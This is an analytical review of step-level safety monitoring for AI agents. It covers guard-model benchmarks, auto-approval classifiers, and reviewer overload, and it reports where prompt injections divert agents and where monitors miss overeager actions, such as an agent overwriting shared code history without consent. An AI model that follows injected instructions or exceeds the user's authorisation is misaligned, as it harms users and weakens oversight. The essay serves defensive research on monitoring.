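Developers often trained older guards on one label for each complete run. A single label takes less work to produce, but it doesn't teach the guard to let the harmless early steps of a bad run proceed. Gu and colleagues applied two guards designed for complete runs, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, at every step. The guards missed 8.2 and 4.7 per cent of unsafe runs respectively, but raised an alarm in 58.7 and 65.3 per cent of safe ones, so a council using either would have to investigate most of its harmless purchases.

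Step labels do not always solve the problem, though. Gu and colleagues trained the same small model with several kinds of reward. The model failed to detect 31.5 per cent of unsafe runs in time when trained with a reward for the whole run, and 34.8 per cent with a standard step-by-step reward. Their own method compares several possible verdicts on the same step, given the same history, and gives safe and unsafe steps equal weight overall. It reduced misses to 26.4 per cent, but raised false alarms to 29.9 per cent of safe runs, from 26.6 per cent with the whole-run reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from greater caution.

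Step labels can also improve judgements of complete runs. Average accuracy on three sets of complete runs rose from 80.4 to 83.8 per cent when Zheng and colleagues added examples that stopped partway through.

### Detection and false alarms

The following table gives results from the developers' own tests. Mou and colleagues did not report false alarm rates, but the rates can be calculated from their accuracy, detection rates and numbers of safe and unsafe steps. AgentHarm contains harmful requests and harmless counterparts. AgentDojo tests agents on tasks such as banking and travel while outsiders try to divert them. SafetyDrift contains runs in which risk builds up over several steps, and ASSE-Security covers leaks, unauthorised access and similar problems.

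| Guard | Test | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | AgentHarm, single steps | 97% | 46% |
| TS-Guard | ASB, single steps | 94% | 4% |
| TS-Guard | AgentDojo, single steps | 89% | 7% |
| StepGuard | 100 runs labelled by people | 88% | 24% |
| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift, whole runs | 96% | 4% |
| DreamGuard | AgentDojo, whole runs | 77% | 29% |
| DreamGuard | ASB, whole runs | 74% | 14% |
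| DreamGuard | ASSE-Security, whole runs | 77% | 10% |

Rates for steps and runs are not comparable, because a run counts as flagged if any of its steps is flagged. In Zheng and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, an agent made about four tool calls per task. If false alarms were independent, flagging 7 per cent of safe steps would flag about a quarter of safe runs of that length, close to DreamGuard's 29 per cent.

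TS-Guard's figures also depend on whether its middle rating, 0.5, counts as an alarm, as it does in the table. If only a rating of 1 (clearly harmful) counts, TS-Guard catches 53 per cent of the unsafe steps in AgentDojo instead of 89 per cent.

General models that haven't been trained to check actions for harm can flag far too many safe ones. GPT-4o flagged every unsafe step in AgentDojo, but also about 62 per cent of the safe steps. Mou and colleagues attribute the false alarms to prompt injections in the history, which led several models to classify harmless actions as dangerous.

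Zheng and colleagues show how developers can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. After its first stage of training, StepGuard caught 91.1 per cent of unsafe cases and flagged 30.7 per cent of safe ones. When they then gave more weight during training to whichever group the guard was judging less accurately, detection fell to 86.4 per cent and false alarms to 21.6 per cent. A fixed extra weight for safe cases cut false alarms further, to 14.6 per cent, but detection dropped to 77.5 per cent. Which of these is best depends on how harmful a wrong order is compared with a needless delay.

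StepSafe learned from its own false alarms during training. The model wrote rules to explain why a type of alarm was unnecessary, and the system kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of those alarms and none of the known violations used to test it. Gu and colleagues tested the guard on 327 pairs of runs, each with a safe and an unsafe attempt at the same task. The guard judged both attempts correctly in 75.5 per cent of pairs, up from 68.2 per cent before they added the rules and explanations of real violations.

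They also ran 14 guards and general models through five benchmarks with a total of 4,033 runs, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Model | Unsafe runs stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 60.6% | 24.2% |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 72.4% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 78.3% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% |

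Gu and colleagues developed StepSafe, so its lead over the other two guards needs independent confirmation. They had less reason to favour the general models, which did best overall. For a purchase with a few hundred steps, a large general model may be the better checker. The small guards, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, make more sense where speed, cost or confidentiality matters.

### Judging the present action or forecasting risk

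TS-Guard reads the history, but its instructions tell it three times to judge only the current action. Lin and colleagues argue that this misses risks that build up over several actions. In their example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link, which exposes the file even though each operation is routine.

DreamGuard keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far. When the agent proposes an action, the system predicts how the action would change that summary and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action would cause immediate harm, and the other estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

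The second score learns from steps shortly before a hazard. If the hazard comes at step *h*, a step *t* up to three steps earlier gets the target

$$\exp\left(-\frac{h - t - 1}{1.5}\right)$$

This is 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the one before that and 0.26 for the third. A single low score means little, so DreamGuard combines the immediate score with a long-running average and a recent average of the second score. In simplified form, with equal weights, values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 combine to

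$$1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.5) = 0.76$$

Three modest signs of risk can therefore put an action on hold, but only an immediate score that passes a separate threshold can block it.

On the SafetyDrift benchmark, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. This is promising, but the test was small. The reported rates fit a set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, where a single run changes a rate by 3.7 percentage points. DreamGuard had also trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, with the same thresholds, it intervened early in only 34.8 per cent of unsafe runs.

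A warning can come too early. The agent has to open all the bids before it can leak a price, but it also has to open them to compare them fairly. Gu and colleagues count an intervention two or more steps before the last chance as too early, because it may interrupt harmless work. The smaller StepSafe model intervened at the last chance or one step before it in 59.1 per cent of unsafe runs, and earlier than that in 19.5 per cent.

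Opposite behaviours therefore score well in the two studies. Lin and colleagues' approach suits harms that are hard to stop once they start, while Gu and colleagues' suits work that every interruption seriously disrupts. Neither forecast replaces the running total of emissions required to enforce a cap.

DreamGuard's main practical advantage is speed. It averaged 25 milliseconds per call, while Zheng and colleagues measured 600 milliseconds for StepGuard and 916 for TS-Guard on their own equipment. These delays would hardly matter in a laptop purchase that takes weeks.

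### Ending the run or letting the agent try again

When a guard model classifies an action as unsafe, the system can end the run or return the guard's analysis to the agent and let the agent choose another action. Mou and colleagues compared these two responses on AgentDojo, using TS-Guard as the guard model for both.

| Agent and response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
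| GPT-4o, no guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, run ends | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o, feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run ends | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback stopped nearly as many attacks as ending the run did, and it did not reduce the useful work completed. With GPT-4o it increased that work, because the unguarded agent often abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker's. The other agent was harder to divert, and feedback increased its completed work by almost nothing. In the laptop example, ending the run would leave the schools without laptops because of one line in a brochure, while feedback would let the agent ignore the line and keep comparing bids.

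In an ASB test with the smaller agent, giving it the analysis as well as the rating reduced the attack success rate from 26.0 to 7.0 per cent and raised the task completion rate from 52.5 to 58.1 per cent. The feedback increased the text the agents had to read by 36 per cent for GPT-4o and 89 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, although both needed fewer steps.

Agents do not have to follow this feedback, however, and Mou and colleagues note that they sometimes fail to take it fully into account. A payment or a message to a bidder should therefore stay blocked until a new version passes, no matter how many attempts that takes.

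In other tests of working agents, the checks had little effect on task completion in some settings and greatly reduced it in others. Zheng and colleagues added StepGuard to a newer agent that completed 89.7 per cent of its AgentDojo tasks without it. Successful attacks fell from 25.1 to 1.2 per cent, and completed tasks rose slightly, to 90.7 per cent. On AgentDyn, a similar test with more changeable tasks, attacks fell from 21.2 to 9.3 per cent and completed tasks from 73.3 to 66.7 per cent. On AgentHarm, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks (52.8 per cent, down from 70.9).

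Lin and colleagues tested an agent on 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless tasks. The agent avoided harm in 9 of the unsafe cases without a guard, 35 with DreamGuard and 32 with TS-Guard. It completed 49 of the harmless tasks without a guard and 47 with either guard.

Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe on recorded runs. Their "utility" is the share of safe runs that the guard never flagged, which was 80.0 per cent for the smaller version. It does not measure how much work an agent would finish after a question or a stop.

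### How far the tests reach

All four projects deal mainly with security. The typical unsafe case is an agent that obeys a malicious user, follows an outsider's hidden instruction, leaks data or exceeds its permissions. Prompt injections in material the agent reads account for 62.9 per cent of the 10,815 examples from which Zheng and colleagues drew their training set. Prompt injection and unauthorised access make up 63 of the 100 cases in Lin and colleagues' test with a working agent, and none of that test's categories concerns fairness or the environment.

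Two of the projects include fairness. The instructions for TS-Guard list "bias or discrimination" among nine kinds of risk, but the rules for labelling its test steps concern malicious requests and attackers' tools, so a high score on that test is not evidence that TS-Guard would notice unfair treatment of a small bidder. StepSafe, by Gu and colleagues, has categories for unjust treatment of a person or group and for ecological damage, and is the only one of the four guards with an explicit environmental category. However, its overall scores combine every kind of harm, so they do not show how well it recognises either of these.

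Good labels would not be enough either, because the model's input may lack the evidence needed to detect a harm. The history can include the agent's messages to every bidder but not a year of rejection rates, and none of the four input formats specifically requires emissions figures.

The test cases also differ from ordinary use. Many rely on simulated tools, and about half of ASB's attack tools have names or descriptions that make their purpose obvious, such as "DestructiveMaintenance". A real supplier portal would not have a name like this. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover fully open sets of tools, longer jobs, several agents working together or attackers who adapt to the guard.

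Zheng and colleagues had people label 100 runs from an NVIDIA collection that was not used to train StepGuard. StepGuard judged 82 per cent of the runs correctly, and TS-Guard 56 per cent. TS-Guard had judged 85 to 95 per cent of steps correctly in Mou and colleagues' tests, but some of the drop may come from the change of task, because it was trained on single steps and the NVIDIA test used complete runs. A council would still be wise to try any guard on its own past purchases before relying on it.

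Unsafe cases are also far more common in these tests than a well-run council should expect. They made up half of the 100 NVIDIA runs. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 purchases involve an unsafe action and the smaller StepSafe model performs as it did on the benchmarks. It would stop about 7 of the 10 in time and raise false alarms in about 198 of the other 990. Officials would have to look into about 28 safe purchases for every unsafe one the model stopped.

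## Tests in which every part passes and the whole fails

Fact checkers split texts into statements much as agents split tasks into subtasks. A text is easier to manipulate than a purchase, so researchers can write one in which every statement is true but the whole is misleading, and test whether a checker notices.

### How fact checkers split a text

A typical checker splits a text into single claims, compares each claim with evidence, and combines the verdicts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) splits text in five stages. A language model divides each sentence into single statements, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds context such as presuppositions, and revises claims that nobody could verify objectively. For example, "It won because it was cheaper" might become "Supplier A won the laptop contract because its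 bid was lower than Supplier B's."

The rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) leave out opinions and pure conclusions, so these never reach the checker, even though misleading combinations of true facts often appear in conclusions. The rules also treat "the supplier says its factories are clean" as a claim about what the supplier said, so a checker can confirm it from a brochure without finding out anything about the factories.

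*Fact in Fragments* (2025) gives the checker the original claim as context for each fact, but still computes the final verdict from the verdicts on individual facts. This composition rule works only if splitting preserves the meaning of the whole. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting preserves even truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. This matters less for arithmetic. One system in the survey, which checks financial claims against filed accounts, accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92 of them.

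### True statements in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test this weakness. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a text puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event happened.

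They made the lies from 1,303 summaries of literary works and television episodes:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the events of a true summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list to a chosen degree.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it.

The degree of shuffling is the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. Eight events make 28 pairs, so a text with seven pairs reversed has a degree of 0.25. The lies that are easiest to detect have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90. The hardest have a degree of 0.05 to 0.15, so they are almost the same as the truth. Two people inspected 200 of the lies and found that at least 96 per cent at every level had changed the meaning and at least 98 per cent had kept the events intact.

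The scores below are the chance, in per cent, that a checker rates a true summary above a lie. Guessing gives 50.

| Checker | What it judges | Average | Hardest lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Single facts | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.63 | 56.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.49 | 59.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore | Single facts and the order of events | 65.25 | 57.87 |

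FactScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so the same model did almost 14 points better when it was given the whole text than when it judged facts separately. Newer models would probably do better on whole texts, but they could not improve FactScore much, because it checks one fact at a time and has no information about the order of the facts.

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source. The score is

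$$\alpha \times S_E \times S_O + (1 - \alpha) \times S_D$$

where *S*_E and *S*_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, *S*_O is 1 minus the degree of shuffling, and α is the share of all facts that are events. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all correct, with seven of the 28 pairs reversed. It scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, whereas a simple share of correct facts would give it 1.

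The hardest lies remain difficult to detect because small mistakes by the checker can outweigh the penalty for putting events in the wrong order. The same text with three reversed pairs scores 0.91, while a truthful text scores 0.90 if the checker wrongly rejects one of its eight events. DoveScore beats the same model reading the whole text at once by only one point, so checking the order does little more than restore what splitting had removed.

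It also covers only one kind of relation. Another approach is to write the relations into the claims, as the five-stage procedure does. A checker can reject the claim "Mike attacked Amy because she went out with John". But the splitter would have to notice relations that the text only implies, and 50 facts have 1,225 possible pairs. MontageLie did not test this approach. One model wrote all of its lies, in English, so they may differ from those that people write.

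A report on the council's laptop purchase could mislead the council in the same way. Suppose the report states that the council tightened the battery requirement, that two bidders dropped out, and that the eventual winner then sent its offer. A document proves each event. But if the offer actually came first, the council may have changed the requirement to fit it. An auditor should therefore check the order of the dates as well as whether each document exists.

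### Fair components in a recommender system

Recommender systems usually multiply scores from several models, often built by different teams. The Google paper *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the risk with four books. One model predicts the chance that a reader will click on a book, and another predicts the rating the reader will give it after clicking.

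| | Non-white author, book 1 | Non-white author, book 2 | White author, book 1 | White author, book 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each model alone puts one book from each group in the top two. The product puts both books by white authors on top.

This is a constructed case, as are Dwork and Ilvento's examples of fair classifiers that combine badly. Wang and colleagues also measured a large recommender system already in use, which had one model for clicks and two for different signs of user satisfaction. They took pairs of items, one from each of two groups, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 74.1 per cent of the time when the clicked item came from one group, but only 58.6 per cent when it came from the other. They then adjusted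 the recorded scores to simulate what would happen if each model treated the groups equally.

| Models made fair | Gap between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| Clicks only | 9.4 |
| First satisfaction model only | 7.4 |
| Second satisfaction model only | 12.1 |
| All three | 2.2 |

Improving the parts therefore removed most of the unfairness in the whole. A gap of 2.2 points remained, even though each adjusted model had no gap. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness, the gap was between 6.7 and 8.8 points when they corrected one model and 1.3 points when they corrected all three.

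They attribute the good result to most of the models' scores rising and falling together. They also prove that, for one measure of fairness, combining fair models produces a fair system if each group's scores and their sums are distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. But in their artificial data, when the two scores moved in opposite directions in one group, the gap in how prominently the system displayed the groups was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is equal and 1 gives one group everything. A simple adjustment to one model reduced the gap to 0.15, but adjusting both models the same way reduced it only to 0.39. A more thorough adjustment to both reduced it to 0.25.

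Correcting one model can even make the whole system less fair if its bias had been cancelling out an opposite bias in another model, so a correction is worth simulating first. For example, if the council's system ranked bids by multiplying a price score by a reliability score, the council could recalculate last year's rankings with a corrected reliability score before changing anything.

### Bias in teams of language models

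Language models that discuss a decision can influence each other, so their combined bias is harder to predict. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested 20 teams of three models. The teams judged credit risk or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They discussed each case until they agreed or reached the limit of five rounds. One measure of bias was the difference between the teams' accuracy when judging men and when judging women.

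In one team, the members had differences of 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when they worked alone. Together, they had a difference of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how they exchanged answers. An auditor who allowed up to 0.12 would have passed every member and failed the team. In another team, the members' differences ranged from 0.095 to 0.109, and the team's was lower than any of theirs, at 0.092 or 0.077.

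Individual examples like these are weak evidence, because the income test used only 488 people. If a third of them were women, three more wrong answers about women would change the difference by about 0.02. The overall pattern is more informative. Moving from a single member to its team reduced the difference in accuracy by a median of 3 per cent on income and 8 per cent on credit, but in the worst twentieth of comparisons the difference grew by at least 38 per cent on income and 45 per cent on credit. A council that tested only the members would usually overestimate the team's difference slightly, but would occasionally underestimate it by a large amount.

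Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted the bias themselves, which let them compare each agent's effect with the joint effect. Their agents predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told some agents to favour female students in borderline cases and measured

$$\text{shift} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_m - b_m)$$

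where *b* and *r* are the predicted failure rates before and after the instruction, for female (*f*) and male (*m*) students. If the rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent for female students and rises from 30 to 35 per cent for male students, the shift is 0.15.

In the largest system, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made a prediction. A conventional statistical model made its own prediction, and a judge agent decided whenever the two predictions differed. The results for mathematics students were as follows.

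| Model | Sum of the shifts with one biased agent at a time | Shift with all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |

With Gemini 3, the joint effect was almost twice the sum of the agents' separate effects, probably because biased predictions disagree with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to a judge that is also biased. A biased judge alone had an effect of only 0.008. If an auditor had allowed each agent a shift of up to 0.15, all three would have passed, and even adding up their shifts would have underestimated the joint effect.

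Wu, Jiang and colleagues write that similar patterns appear across models, but their figures only partly support this. The joint effect was smaller than the sum for three of the five models, and GPT-5.4's excess over the sum was close to the margin of error. In a simpler system without a judge, Gemini 3 also had a joint effect below the sum (0.497 compared with 0.704). In these tests, biases don't combine by a single rule, even within one model, so they can only be measured reliably in the complete system.

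### Safety on unfamiliar tasks

An agent that behaves safely on familiar tasks may not behave safely on new ones. This can happen within a single task, so it is a different problem from combining approved parts. It still matters for step checks, because an agent that splits its own work keeps creating subtasks that nobody has tested it on.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the cause lies partly in safety itself. They analysed a simple control problem in which a controller steers a system and each task assigns different costs to different deviations. For every task there is a best controller that ignores disturbances and a safe controller that does as well as possible under the worst ones. They compared how sharply each controller changes when the task changes slightly. The measure is the Lipschitz constant *L*,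 the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it. A high constant generally makes it harder to work out the right controller for a new task from examples of other tasks. Under certain technical conditions, they prove that

$$L_{\text{safe}} \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A \rVert \, (2 + 4 \lVert B \rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1} \rVert)} \times L_{\text{unsafe}}$$

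Here *A* describes how much of the system's state carries over to the next moment, *B* the effect of the controller's actions, and *R* how heavily those actions are penalized. The factor α is at most 1 and depends on how these matrices are aligned. In a one-dimensional system, α is 1. If *B* and *R* are also 1 and *A* is 0.01, the safe constant is at least 17 times the other constant. If *A* is 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that it is at least 0.83 times the other, which does not establish that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe constant was consistently higher, even where the theorem does not guarantee it.

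They also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. Its safe teachers either avoided forbidden zones or prepared for disturbing forces. The other agent, a language model with a billion parameters, did office tasks in customer-management software. Its safe teacher followed rules such as notifying the user before saving personal information. The table gives the distance between each agent's actions and its teacher's, but the units differ between the two settings.

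| Agent and teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Office agent, safe teacher | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Office agent, teacher ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

On new office tasks, the error grew by 57 per cent with the safe teacher and by 7 per cent with the other teacher, plausibly because safe behaviour depends on more details of the task. A new target changes a direct flight path only slightly, but it may move the safe route to the other side of a forbidden zone. Likewise, a new kind of customer record may need the same clicks as a familiar one but different permission from the customer.

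The errors measure how closely an agent imitates its teacher and do not count accidents or broken rules. Slutzky and colleagues studied only agents that learn from a teacher, and their theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden zones. A larger model might transfer safe behaviour better than one with a billion parameters.

### Splitting and delegating work

Two studies count against the claim by MAKER's developers that giving each agent a narrow task makes AI safer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's rate of harmful outcomes rose from 73.0 to 92.7 per cent when it worked as part of a multi-agent system. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation raised one model's rate of fully carrying out hazardous requests from 30.6 to 77.6 per cent, although the rate fell for two of the six models tested.

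### How common the gap is

A single case is enough to prove that acceptable parts can make an unacceptable whole. Controlled tests can also identify the cause. MontageLie changes only the order of events, so the order must be what makes the text misleading. In the recommender system, Wang and colleagues could correct one model at a time and see how much of the gap disappeared.

A council cannot use these tests to estimate how often steps it has approved will together lead to a bad purchase, because researchers chose or built the cases. MontageLie has four lies for every true summary it starts from, a ratio that can't be applied to ordinary reports. Wu, Jiang and colleagues instructed their agents to be biased. Madigan and colleagues came closer to a survey by testing 20 teams, but they assembled the teams themselves and used only two datasets.

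To estimate how often a purchase that passes every step is still unacceptable as a whole, the council would need a random sample of purchases that passed every step. Someone who had not seen the step verdicts would then judge each purchase as a whole. If they found none of 300 purchases unacceptable, the council could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. That figure would apply only to similar purchases by the same system, and only to faults that the person judging them could recognise.

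## What deployed agents show about step-by-step approval

Published records of deployed agents mostly count how often people approve, interrupt or review the agents' work, which is easier than judging the finished jobs. The records also come mainly from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by customers' agents, and nearly half were in software engineering.

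### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic sees this high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

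The approval rate alone can't prove that. If one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them, and someone who never read the requests would approve 100 per cent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent takes over the approvals. That agent does process every request it receives, and OpenAI reports that it approves around 99 per cent.

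People object more often to plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command does, so this rate is not a clean measure of attention either. But users evidently have views about how the agent would split the task, which a plan shows and checks on single steps miss.

Planting a bad request and counting who refuses it is a much better test of attention. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The published totals are enough to complete the table.

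| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, which is strong evidence that repetition reduces attention. The 13.6 per cent figure is less certain because the testers were working in somebody else's test environment, where a mistake would not affect them, and people may take more care with their own files.

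The table also shows how little a second checker would have added. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode followed by a tester would have caught 89.6 per cent, barely more than auto mode alone, even though a tired person is a different kind of checker from a language model.

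Many agent actions run without a request for human approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or turned off approval requests for shell commands.

### How approval changes with experience

In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 per cent of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent for experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

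Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less impressed, and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. The reasons people interrupt are what matter for safety. Claude itself sorted these reasons, and the most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Stopping a harmful action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have had that effect.

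Some of the trend may also reflect who kept using the agent, since people who trusted it from the start were probably more likely to reach 750 sessions. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction.

People also approve single actions less often on complex tasks, where approval would seem to matter most. Among customers' agents, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

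### What automated approval gets wrong

Auto mode lets the agent read files, search them and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control lets people review and undo the edits. A classifier, a language model with written rules, checks almost everything else. Its fast first stage either allows an action or flags it, and errs towards blocking. If the action is flagged, a second stage reasons about it and decides. Anthropic measured the errors on real harmless actions, on real cases where the agent had exceeded what the user wanted, and on invented attempts to leak data.

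| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The remaining false alarms do little damage because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

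In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Consent is the only ethical criterion that these deployed checks test at scale, and the classifier is weakest at judging it.

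Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, to prevent the agent's justifications from influencing its decisions. This applies the earlier advice to show a checker the raw log. The classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results.

Auto mode also addresses a gap in the general procedure for splitting tasks, which gives the parent a subtask's answer without the working. When an agent hands a subtask to a copy of itself, the parent's instruction replaces the user's request, so anything the copy does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the subtask before the copy starts. When the copy finishes, the classifier reads its full history of actions and attaches a warning to the answer if it finds a problem. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks.

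Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker than its experiment with testers. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade them for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on what the system flags. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful. If the system flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent with no difference in safety. A rate for all sessions would show whether flagging explains the gap, but Anthropic does not give one.

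Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in an outside stress test of deliberately ambiguous cases. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, so the figure shows a weakness in auto mode's classifier but does not estimate its usual error rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

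### When output outgrows the reviewers

Programmers have long bundled related changes into a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. One pull request can contain hundreds of an agent's steps, so this review could catch problems that approving single steps misses, if somebody has time for it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, meeting the target in the tenth month.

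| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Load per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that went in without human review rose more than the percentage did. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number of reviews with comments also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were not working less. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

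He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. Review thinned out because there was so much more to review, whoever had written it.

The share of pull requests that merely undid earlier ones stayed flat, and the share that reviewers accepted stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues count this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. An acceptance rate means little once the reviewers have changed, and developers undo only the faults that somebody notices, so a privacy leak or an unfair scoring rule can remain in working code for years.

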